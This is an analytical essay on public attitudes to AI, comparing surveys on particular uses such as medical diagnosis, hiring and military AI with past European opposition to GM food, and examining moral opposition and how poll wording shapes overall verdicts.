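On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that exempt some gene-edited plants from the restrictions on GM organisms, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026). Ekō's *Poll* (2025) reports that 82% of Danes wanted to keep the strict rules, and ARCHE NOAH's *New Survey* (2026) reports that over 80% of people in five countries rejected patents on plants or animals. Both organisations campaign against the changes, so their figures need some caution. The objection to patents is about who controls the food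 supply, so proof that the plants were safe would not answer it.

The gap between medicine and farming seems to persist. Seed World's *New Report Highlights Trust Gap in Agricultural Innovation* describes a 2025 survey of more than 13,000 people in 13 countries, who were less enthusiastic about new technology in agriculture than in health. One of the organisations behind it was the investment arm of Bayer, which sells seeds and medicines.

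### What carries over to AI

The European dispute shows that people can welcome one use of a technology and reject another, and that their reasons can include who benefits and whom they trust. The same reasons could apply to AI. A woman who has AI-supported screening bears its risks but may also gain from it, like a patient taking a GM medicine. When software replaces a clerk, the clerk loses a job while the employer keeps the savings. An applicant rejected by software may never find out that AI was involved, just as shoppers didn't know they were buying GM soya.

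But GM medicines and GM crops are separate products. The European Union could stop approving new crops in 1998 while diabetics went on using insulin from GM bacteria. Some AI is similar. A hospital could keep its mammogram software even if the government banned AI in hiring. But a general-purpose language model can summarise medical notes, sort job applications and do a clerk's work, and withdrawing it would end all of these uses. To keep only some of them, a government would have to control what each customer does with the model, which is harder than deciding which seeds a company may sell.

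AI also differs from the first GM foods in that many people have seen for themselves that it can be useful. This may make them more favourable towards it, but not necessarily less concerned about its dangers. In the 1999 survey, perceived risk made the most difference to support among people who saw a benefit. If the same is true of AI, perceived danger will make the most difference to support among the people who find it most useful.

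## Surveys that ask about AI one use at a time

When people rate uses of AI separately, their answers vary widely from use to use, as Europeans' answers did for gene technology. Germans on average found AI medical diagnosis useful and somewhat risky, but disliked the idea of AI choosing the treatment. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, but they didn't necessarily judge each use as wholly good or wholly dangerous.

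Many surveys cover only one area, such as healthcare, education or self-driving cars, and Biały and colleagues compare them in their review. But the wording of questions differs between surveys, which may explain a difference in their results. It is safer to compare uses that the same survey covers on the same scales.

### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people who broadly matched the German population. Each person read 15 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time, drawn at random from a list of 71, and rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it was positive or negative overall (the paper's term for this is "value"). About 230 people rated each scenario.

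The researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100% to +100%, with zero as the midpoint. These figures are not shares of people. For example, the +32.3% for the usefulness of medical diagnosis is equivalent to an average of about 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 6. These are the average ratings for some of the scenarios on health and work, with criminal misuse for comparison:

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
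|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +19.7% | +5.2% | +31.1% | +23.8% |
| helps me with my tasks | +39.4% | +2.3% | +29.4% | +17.6% |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47.0% | +20.9% | +32.3% | +16.0% |
| creates many jobs | −30.5% | +29.0% | +2.0% | −4.9% |
| decides on medical treatments | +29.7% | +45.9% | +5.8% | −15.1% |
| threatens my professional future | −17.8% | +15.1% | −20.0% | −27.7% |
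| destroys many jobs | +45.7% | +48.7% | −13.6% | −33.5% |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | +24.5% | +58.0% | −29.7% | −45.5% |
| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | +68.4% | −27.0% | −66.1% |

Of all 71 scenarios, people rated medical diagnosis highest for usefulness and "improves our health" highest for value. They rated criminal misuse lowest for value and thought it was one of the most likely scenarios. Someone who expects AI to improve healthcare could therefore still have a low opinion of AI as a whole.

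In medicine, people's views seem to depend heavily on how much AI decides. When the scenario changed from diagnosing patients to deciding on their treatment, perceived risk more than doubled and most of the perceived benefit disappeared. When Brauner and colleagues asked people to choose the most important aim for governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, far more than chose any other aim. Radiologists kept that control in the Swedish screening trial by making the final decisions. People might therefore rate AI-supported screening better than they rated AI that "carries out" diagnoses, though the survey didn't ask about it.

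Respondents expected AI to destroy many jobs but not to threaten their own careers, partly because 22.5% of them were retired. The rest may have thought of job loss as something that happens to other people, which is easier to believe when the harm is spread across many people.

On average, people rated 29 of the 71 scenarios as both risky and useful, so the ratings don't divide the scenarios into good and bad ones. They rated another 39 as risky but not useful. Only three were on the safe side of the midpoint: AI that is humorous, AI that creates valuable art, and AI that keeps old people company. Only the last of these was also on the useful side.

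However, averages can hide divided opinion. If half the respondents thought a scenario very useful and fairly safe, and the other half thought it very dangerous and fairly useless, its average ratings could make it look both risky and useful even though nobody saw it that way.

Some answers suggest that a general dislike of AI affected people's judgement. Respondents gave slightly negative values to AI that creates many jobs, makes many people wealthier (−9.5%) or increases social justice (−8.6%), although these outcomes are good almost by definition. They also thought all three unlikely, so they may have had trouble imagining them. But they rated AI that creates jobs nearly 29 points above AI that destroys them, so they were not responding only to the word "AI".

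### Two correlations between risk and benefit

Brauner and colleagues found that people tended to see less benefit in AI where they saw more risk. Scenarios rated riskier on average also tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. The pattern also held between people, with a correlation of −0.64 between each person's average risk and benefit ratings over 15 scenarios.

Neither correlation shows how one person judges one use. In this invented example, two people rate two uses of AI from 1 to 6:

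| | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anna on reading scans | 4 | 6 |
| Anna on sorting job applications | 5 | 5 |
| Ben on reading scans | 5 | 5 |
| Ben on sorting job applications | 6 | 4 |

On average, sorting applications is rated riskier than reading scans (5.5 against 4.5) and less beneficial (4.5 against 5.5). Ben's averages differ from Anna's in the same way. Both correlations are therefore −1. Yet every rating is above the midpoint of 3.5, so Anna and Ben each think both uses are risky and useful.

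The choice of scenarios may also have contributed to the first correlation, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. Usefulness and danger are unrelated when all four combinations of useful or useless with safe or dangerous are equally common, as in the earlier example about bans. But researchers have little reason to ask about useless, safe things, and leaving those out makes the correlation among the rest −0.5. This is close to what the survey found, and it needs no psychological explanation. The choice of scenarios would not explain the correlation across people, because each person received a random selection.

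Brauner and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias in which people play down the benefits of things they find risky, as the affect heuristic predicts. A better test would be to compare the roughly 230 people who rated a single scenario, such as medical diagnosis. When Finucane and colleagues did this for older technologies, the average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was only −0.12 among students with no time limit. Brauner and colleagues have published their raw data, so other researchers could do the same for AI.

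### Why two ratings predict the third so well

In the journal version of the paper, *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers report that risk and benefit account for 96.5% of the variation in value between scenarios. Leaving out two small terms that were not statistically significant, their model is:

*V* ≈ 0.672*B* − 0.490*R*

*V* is the average value of a scenario, *B* its perceived benefit and *R* its perceived risk. For AI that destroys many jobs, the formula gives 0.672 × (−13.6) − 0.490 × 48.7, or about −33, close to the actual value of −33.5. For medical diagnosis it gives about +11, somewhat below the actual +16.

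Benefit has the larger weight, which fits Gaskell and colleagues' argument that Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it. Brauner and colleagues used one of the omitted terms to test whether the weight of risk depends on benefit, as it did for GM food. They found no clear sign of this, but they compared scenarios, whereas Gaskell and colleagues compared people.

The 96.5% figure may be so high partly because the questions about benefit and value measure nearly the same thing, and not only because people weigh risk against benefit consistently. Someone who has just called a scenario "useful" is likely to call it "positive" too. The correlation between average benefit and average value was 0.90, so benefit alone accounts for about 82% of the variation. Similarly, whether people enjoyed a film would predict very well whether they call it good, but it wouldn't explain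 what makes a film good.

Averaging also makes the model look more powerful. With about 230 ratings per scenario, most of the differences between individuals cancel out, leaving mainly the differences between scenarios for the model to predict. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 58 points for single ratings of value but only about 21 points for the 71 averages. Variation is measured by the square of the standard deviation, so differences between scenarios made up about 14% of the variation in single ratings, and the 96.5% is a share of that 14%.

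The rest of the variation is better evidence of whether people judge AI as a whole. By a rough calculation from the researchers' significance tests, about 30% of the variation in single ratings came from some people being more favourable than others across their scenarios, which includes any habit of choosing high or low numbers. The remaining 55% or so came from people reacting differently to particular scenarios, and from chance. So a person's general attitude mattered about twice as much as which scenario they were rating, but the two together explain less than half of the variation.

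### Where AI experts and the public differ

A second paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The journal version is titled *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). On average, the experts saw less risk in the scenarios than the public did (+19.3% against +34.7%) and more benefit (+15.3% against −5.2%). The experts' average value rating was still slightly negative, at −4.0%, because the list contains many unpleasant scenarios.

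The experts were not more positive about everything:

| In ten years, AI… | Value for the public | Value for experts |
|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | +16.0% | +60.5% |
| decides on medical treatments | −15.1% | +38.5% |
| creates many jobs | −4.9% | +44.0% |
| destroys many jobs | −33.5% | +2.9% |
| supervises our behaviour in public | −21.9% | −51.0% |
| divides society | −40.1% | −78.1% |

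Surprisingly, the experts thought job destruction was nearly as risky as the public did, but also somewhat useful, and their overall verdict was close to neutral. They may have been thinking of higher productivity, or of tedious work that nobody would miss. They may also have expected other people to bear the losses. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the smaller gaps in the table could be partly due to chance, but the gap of more than 50 points on medical treatment is too large for that.

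Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does, which is true when comparing people. Between two members of the public who saw the same benefit in AI, the one who rated its risk 10 points higher tended to rate its overall value 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the difference was only 2.0 points, so the more worried experts were not much more negative about AI overall than their colleagues. But when the researchers compared scenarios, 10 points of extra risk lowered the value rating by about 5 points in both groups.

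The link between seeing more risk and seeing less benefit was also weaker among the experts, with a correlation across people of −0.30, compared with −0.64 for the public. Knowing more about AI may help people judge risk and benefit separately. But the experts differed from the public in other ways too. The researchers recruited them through their own academic contacts and by emailing people with recent publications, and most of those invited did not take part. AI researchers also have a professional interest in AI's success.

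The Pew Research Center found similar gaps in the United States in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It reported that 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, while 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. If the same members of the public answered both questions, at least 21% of them expected a positive effect on medical care but not on jobs.

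### When risk and benefit are not enough

People can object to a use of AI for reasons other than danger or uselessness. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 applications, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons, with each person judging 12. For each application, people first ticked which of five descriptions applied: it was risky, created benefit for someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. They then rated its acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

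The researchers used the share of people who ticked each quality to predict the average acceptability of each application. They fitted the model to 99 applications, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in acceptability, a figure that also appears in the journal version, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (2026). With only risk and benefit in the model, the figure fell to 69.6%.

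These are the results for some of the medical and workplace applications:

| Application | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 35% | 63% | 21% | 40% | 44% |
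| Diagnosing mental health conditions | 3.10 | 82% | 30% | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 24% | 63% | 49% |

Medical uses appear near both the top and the bottom of this table, so "medical AI" is too broad a category to judge as a whole. Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found people accepted AI more readily for administrative and supporting tasks in healthcare than for diagnosing and treating patients on its own.

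People rated replacing a worker about as acceptable as sorting emergency patients, although far fewer thought it risky and far more thought it beneficial. The other three qualities explain only part of this. The weights that Eriksson and colleagues report for organisations' uses of AI give predicted scores of about 4.0 for replacing a worker and 3.5 for sorting patients. The model may be missing who loses. People could tick that replacing a worker benefits "someone", such as the employer, but they had no box for whether it harms someone else. However, the prediction errors are small enough to be due to chance, since only about 70 people rated each application.

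Benefit also mattered less for organisations' uses than for personal ones. It was the strongest predictor of whether people accepted uses such as letting AI manage the shopping, but its effect was not statistically significant for uses by employers, hospitals and governments. This would make sense if people care who benefits. Someone who uses AI to order groceries gets the benefit, whereas a company that uses it to set wages may keep the benefit for itself. PABE's discussion groups made a similar complaint about GM food.

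The two surveys asked for different judgements, so the fall to 69.6% does not necessarily mean that risk and benefit explain less than Brauner and colleagues thought. Calling something "positive" is close to calling it useful, while calling it "acceptable" leaves more room for moral objections. The American averages also came from fewer people, and a tick-box is a cruder measure than a six-point scale.

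Some of the 91.4% may come from people keeping their answers consistent. Someone who finds a romance with a robot unacceptable may also tick "risky" and "dishonest" to express disapproval. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues separated people who accepted each application from those who rejected it, then averaged the two groups' views of its qualities, giving each group equal weight. With these measures, the model still predicted 46.6% of the variation. The true influence of the five qualities could be larger, because this method also removes real differences in what people believe.

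The two groups largely agreed about which applications were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69), but agreed much less about which were more beneficial (0.20). Disagreement about AI may therefore have more to do with its benefits than its dangers. People may also notice an application's dangers whether or not they approve of it, but admit its benefits only if they do.

The five qualities were fairly independent. Across the 100 applications, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.43, and the average strength of all the correlations was 0.26. A single moral attitude could still lie behind people's views of AI, because these correlations describe differences between applications, not between people. But people's judgements also depended heavily on the application, which accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings of acceptability. This was well above the 14% for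 value in the German survey, perhaps because the American list included more extreme cases.

People who had used a personal AI application tended to find it more acceptable (the typical correlation was 0.34) and to see more benefit and less risk in it. Using it may have reassured them, but people are also more likely to use what they already approve of. The typical correlation between experience and acceptance was lower, at 0.21, for organisations' uses of AI, which people often encounter without choosing to.

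### Does a general attitude carry over to military AI?

Few people have direct experience of military AI, so they might judge it by their general opinion of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Killer Robots* with a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They asked about six military uses, three that involved lethal force and three that did not. Within each set, AI's role ranged from advising a person to acting alone.

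People who thought AI was beneficial for society were more likely to support its military uses, and this belief predicted support better than anything else the researchers measured. The next best predictor was hawkishness, or greater willingness to use military force. Belief in AI's benefits therefore seems to carry over to uses that have little to do with chatbots or medical scans.

Jungherr and colleagues found, however, that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, after accounting for their other attitudes. The researchers had predicted the opposite, which is also what we would expect if people judged AI by a single good or bad feeling. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may not want a rival country to be the only one that has it. Another possibility is that people who expect AI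 to be powerful see it as both more dangerous and more useful to an army.

Support also depended on the use, and was lower when the AI was involved in killing or had more control. In all nine countries, people were least willing to support AI that uses lethal force entirely on its own. Americans in Eriksson and colleagues' survey were similarly opposed to letting AI decide when to launch conventional bombs or missiles, which scored 1.34 out of 7.

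Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making decisions about life and death. This objection was closely linked to opposing fully autonomous killing but only weakly related to support for military AI in general. Many people who hold it may therefore accept an army's use of AI for planning or surveillance. German respondents gave a value of −50.6% to the scenario in which AI "determines warfare", but that phrase could mean anything from advising a general to choosing whom to kill.

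## People who support or oppose AI whatever the evidence

In their survey on military AI, Jungherr and colleagues found that some people object in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. They may not care whether an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a soldier would. This opposition is consequence-insensitive, meaning that people say they would still object even if the AI proved safe and beneficial.

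In American surveys, most people don't oppose the uses of AI that researchers ask about, but most opponents say that no benefit would change their minds. Psychologists disagree about whether to take such answers literally. Some enthusiasts argue just as absolutely that AI development must not slow down.

### A test that began with food

The usual test for this kind of opposition comes from research on "protected" or "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. For example, many people think selling human organs is wrong even if it would leave people better off on average. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) examined whether Americans opposed GM food in the same way.

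In a 2013 survey, 859 people agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first was "I do not oppose this." The second, used to identify people who oppose it whatever the consequences, was that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The third was that allowing a little of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and the fourth was that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

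Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering, and 366 of those opponents (71%) wanted a ban whatever the consequences. The other 56 answered inconsistently, agreeing both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that governments should prohibit it. They had all passed two attention checks, so the questions may be confusing. To express opposition, a person has to disagree with a sentence containing "not".

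Later surveys found even higher shares. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, report that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France were consequence-insensitive. A talk by the same researchers, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), gives these shares of everyone surveyed:

| | Do not oppose | Oppose, depending on consequences | Oppose whatever the consequences |
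|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

The European figures are far above the 24% who completely opposed GM food in the 1999 Eurobarometer survey. Opposition may have grown, but the questions also differed. The newer ones covered animals as well as plants, and people could only agree or disagree, which probably led some who were unsure to answer as opponents.

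### How many people oppose AI in this way

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues looked for the same three signs of a moral objection to AI: indifference to consequences, indifference to quantity, and the belief that it is wrong everywhere. They surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions.

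Between 6% and 44% of people opposed AI, depending on the use. Most people did not oppose even the least popular use, though they may include people with no opinion. Most opponents showed the three signs of a moral objection. If this was true of every use, between 22% and 44% of the sample would reject the least popular use whatever its consequences, and between 3% and 6% would reject the most popular one. For GM food, the American figure was 53%.

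The result has changed somewhat as the researchers have revised *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. In the second version, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four uses, the exception being chatbots, probably the use people knew best. By the fifth version, the researchers were reporting the result for opponents in general, without mentioning an exception. Their conclusion has also become more cautious. At first they attributed resistance to moral beliefs "rather than pragmatic considerations", but after adding two more studies they called it "partly moral".

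One study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. It found that moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about GM organisms and vaccines, and that its use in AI headlines surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But far fewer Americans oppose AI than oppose GM food, so headlines are a poor guide to how many people object. A journalist may also use moral language about a person who misused AI rather than about the technology.

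In the other added study, researchers tested whether moral objections affect behaviour by inviting people from the earlier surveys to do a grading task, 75 days later for one survey and 573 days for the other. Participants could use AI and would benefit from doing so. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation in the earlier surveys used AI 42% less. If the same proportion applies across the scale, someone one standard deviation above the average would use AI about a third as much as someone one standard deviation below it (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

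This is the study's most persuasive evidence, because participants gave up useful help instead of only stating an opinion. But people with high scores may also have had less practice with AI, or trusted it less to grade accurately, and either could explain part of the difference.

### One attitude behind different ratings

People's moral views of different uses of AI also seem to be related. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a few unmeasured variables, called latent factors, could account for the answers to many questions. A single factor for all the uses, rather than one for each, fitted the answers best. People who objected more than others to AI art, for example, also tended to object more to legal AI.

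This may seem to contradict surveys in which people rate some uses of AI far more favourably than others. There is no contradiction, because a factor describes how people differ from one another, while each use can still have its own average. The simplest version of the model is:

*y* = *a* + *f*

Here *y* is how strongly a person objects to a particular use, *a* is the average objection to that use, and *f* is how much more than average the person objects to AI in general. Suppose the average objection on a scale from 0 to 10 is 3 for legal tools and 6 for companions. Three invented people might then answer as follows:

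| | General attitude (*f*) | Objection to legal tools | Objection to companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Erin | +2 | 5 | 8 |

All three object more to companions, by the same 3 points, and yet the single number *f* accounts for every difference between them. If a score of 5 or more counts as opposition, one of the three opposes legal tools and two oppose companions. Dev opposes one use and not the other, so even a perfect single factor would not mean that everyone judges AI as wholly good or wholly dangerous. (Real answers are messier, because a factor can affect some uses more than others and leaves part of each answer unexplained.)

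Whether the factor is moral is less clear. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret it as a general moral sentiment, and earlier versions of their paper argued that this sentiment precedes people's reasons. But someone who distrusts AI companies would also object to most uses, and might have good reasons for the distrust. A statistical model of answers people gave at one time can't show whether the sentiment or the reasons came first.

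Moral objections can also be narrow. The objection that Jungherr and colleagues measured was only weakly related to people's views of military AI in general, which suggests that a single moral feeling about AI doesn't determine all of a person's views on it.

### Do people know what would change their minds?

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argue that people who call themselves absolute opponents of GM food are wrong about their own reasoning. The test for absolutism asks them to imagine great benefits and minor risks, but they believe GM food is harmful and has few benefits, and may be unable to imagine it otherwise. Gray and Schein compare this with asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but because of the harm to children, so the answer doesn't show that they are indifferent to harm.

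They also reanalysed the data from the 2013 survey. The relation between how risky people thought GM food was and how much they supported restricting it was stronger among absolute opponents (a standardised coefficient of 0.56, where 0 means no relation) than among other opponents (0.41). If absolute opponents really ignored consequences, the relation should have been weak among them.

This is a good argument against Scott et al.'s claim that many opponents are "evidence insensitive" and won't be influenced by arguments about risks and benefits. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence*, similarly objected to commentators who took the survey as proof that facts play no part in the opposition. But the argument doesn't refute the idea of a protected value, which is a value that a person refuses to trade for anything else. A person can believe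 that child prostitution is terribly harmful and also refuse to permit it whatever they are offered in return.

The correlation also doesn't show which belief came first. People may call GM food dangerous because they already think it is wrong, as the affect heuristic would predict.

Experiments are more informative, and they suggest that moral opinions can change. Inbar and colleagues reported in a 2019 talk that opposition to engineered food responded specifically to arguments that countered the moral objection. So people whose views don't depend on consequences may still be open to argument, but a campaign about safety may fail to persuade them because it doesn't address their moral objection.

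*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* describes three experiments in which a total of 4,756 Americans read messages opposing crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, both closely related to AI. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people, but the moral ones made them see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, and the non-moral ones made them see it less that way. A single message can evidently change the moral part of an opinion, so that part is not always a deep, long-held conviction. However, all the messages argued against the technology, so the experiments can't show how easily a committed opponent would come to accept it.

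Researchers could test this more directly for AI by giving opponents of a particular use the evidence they say they would ignore. For example, they could tell people who want to ban legal AI about a tool that halved wrongful convictions, then ask whether they still want the ban. If many changed their answer, Gray and Schein would be right that people predict their own reactions badly. If hardly any did, despite believing the result, it would be much harder to doubt that they meant what they said.

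### Absolute arguments for AI

Enthusiasts can also refuse to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, because AI could save people from illness, accidents and war. He called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

Andreessen's argument against delaying AI, unlike an objection on principle, is about consequences, but it counts only the deaths that delay would cause. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cause 10,000 deaths that new medicines would have prevented, but that the extra year of safety work would cut the chance of an accident that kills a million people from 3% to 1%. The delay would then prevent 20,000 expected deaths, twice as many as it caused. If the work cut the chance only to 2.5%, the delay would prevent 5,000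 expected deaths, half as many as it caused. Andreessen may be right that a given delay would do more harm than good, but showing this requires counting the deaths it would prevent as well as those it would cause, and calling delay "murder" discourages people from making that comparison.

Surveys reveal little about how common unconditional support is. The GM food survey counted everyone who did not oppose the technology as a supporter, and it had no statement to identify people who would support it however much harm it did. Researchers could identify such supporters of AI by asking whether development should continue no matter how great the risks and how small the benefits. Without such a question, a survey can make opponents look dogmatic and supporters look reasonable only because it never tested the supporters.

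Interviews with people who work with AI suggest that both its supporters and its opponents can be one-sided. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. The interviews covered topics found in newspaper articles and social media posts, and the main moral debate was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. People who raised moral issues tended to stress either benefits or risks, but not both. The researchers also found that making trade-offs between priorities was one of the four main difficulties people had in making sense of AI.

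The participants had worked in the field for an average of nine years, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But what people stress in an interview may not reflect everything they believe. Someone who spends an interview warning about biased software may take its benefits for granted, and a debate over whether to slow down or speed up AI development encourages people to pick a side. The participants were also not typical even of AI professionals. They came from the attendance lists of online AI events, and 77% were men.

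### Is it a mistake to refuse the trade-off?

The main argument against refusing a technology whatever its benefits is that the refusal may harm other people. Scott et al. give the example of golden rice, which scientists modified to produce a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin is a major health problem in developing countries, yet opponents of genetic modification have strongly resisted programmes to provide the rice to farmers in Africa and Asia. Someone in a rich country who opposes the rice on principle loses nothing by going without it. Similarly, a person who would ban legal AI whatever its benefits may not need it because they can afford a lawyer.

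Refusing AI whatever the evidence also makes it hard to have a useful argument. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people with moral objections to AI typically defended them in practical terms. If someone says that AI makes too many errors, but would still want a ban if it made none, correcting the facts about errors won't change their support for a ban. People often have several reasons for a view and may offer the one they expect a stranger to accept, so the person isn't necessarily rationalising.

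The expected-value formula also can't sensibly represent a wrong that no benefit could outweigh, because that wrong would need a value of minus infinity. Any probability of it, however small, would make the sum minus infinity, so an option with a 1% chance of the wrong would look as bad as one with a 50% chance. Nearly every choice, even driving through a town, carries some chance of such a wrong, so the formula would rule out almost everything.

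The usual solution is to treat the prohibition as a limit on what people may do, not as a harm to be weighed against benefits. A rule against deceiving customers, for example, forbids a company to build a chatbot that pretends to be human. It doesn't require the company to minimise the total amount of deception in the world, or to shut down because a customer might misunderstand something. Such rules are common, and few people find them irrational. A judge who refuses bribes, for instance, doesn't first work out whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

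Such rules make the most sense when the benefits go to someone other than the person who is wronged, but they can also apply when that person benefits. Suppose a lonely man believes he is writing to a woman who loves him, when she is really a company's program. He may be happier than before, and a survey of his well-being would count that as a benefit. Many people would still say that the company has wronged him, and that his happiness doesn't excuse it, because he never had the chance to decide whether he wanted that kind of happiness. Similarly, a defendant sentenced by software, with no human to hear an appeal, has lost some control over his life even if the software is more accurate than judges are.

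A firm rule can also protect people from bad evidence. Companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate its benefits, and most people can't check the companies' claims. Someone who reconsidered every time a company promised a larger benefit would be easy to manipulate.

The survey question does not capture these considerations well because it refers to "risks". The defendant's loss of a human hearing is a certainty rather than a risk, and would remain even if every risk were minor. A person could therefore want to ban automated sentencing "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" while paying close attention to what it does to people.

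Refusing a trade-off is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it is easier to defend when the objection is to a particular wrong than when it is to all AI. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a principled refusal of AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralise things. The case for refusing all AI depends largely on whether the wrong is present in every use of it. Someone who will not accept deception under any circumstances can still learn from evidence about whether a given product deceives people. That person might reject the program that posed as a woman in love but not one that told its users every day that it was a machine, so banning both would require a reason other than deception.

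## National polls on whether AI is good or bad overall

In national polls, more Americans judge AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the answers they can choose from. Across five surveys in 2026, the share with a positive view ranged from 9% to 42%. Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but relatively few seem to think AI brings only danger.

### How the answer options shape the verdict

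In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared the five surveys for the website Our World in Data. All of them used probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. Polls of volunteers can be very misleading. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% of a random sample did.

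Three of the surveys offered a middle answer. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how positive or negative AI's impact on the United States would be over the next ten years, with "equal" as one of the options.

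The other two surveys had no middle answer. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), telephone interviewers asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. The polling company Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

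| Survey (2026) | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News, October | 57% | not offered | 42% |

(The remaining people were unsure or gave no answer.)

The middle answer seems to attract at least as many people who lean towards AI as people who lean against it. If Gallup had dropped its middle answer and got the same result as Ipsos, the 52% who chose the middle would have added 33 points to the positive side and 18 to the negative side. This comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently and the polls were five months apart. Comparing Annenberg's figures with Quinnipiac's gives each side a gain of 16 points. A pollster could settle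 the question by offering the middle answer to a random half of one sample.

Either kind of question can mislead readers. They may see that 9% of Americans think AI does more good than harm and conclude that hardly anyone likes it, or see that 57% call it bad and conclude that most people see nothing good in it.

As Roser points out, negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, but it is too strong to say that this is true "no matter how you ask". When Ipsos asked in the same October poll whether AI was good or bad for people personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also shows that people are less negative about AI's effect on themselves than on society. In February, 40% expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, compared with 31% and 23% for themselves.

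Answers to questions about a single danger vary just as much. A second Quinnipiac University Poll release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in September that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, only 33% told Ipsos there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction. These results are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

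### What the overall verdict leaves out

In February and March 2026, 57% of respondents to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, but only 17% expected it to have a positive impact on the United States overall. So at least 40% expected AI to help medical research but did not expect it to be good for the country overall.

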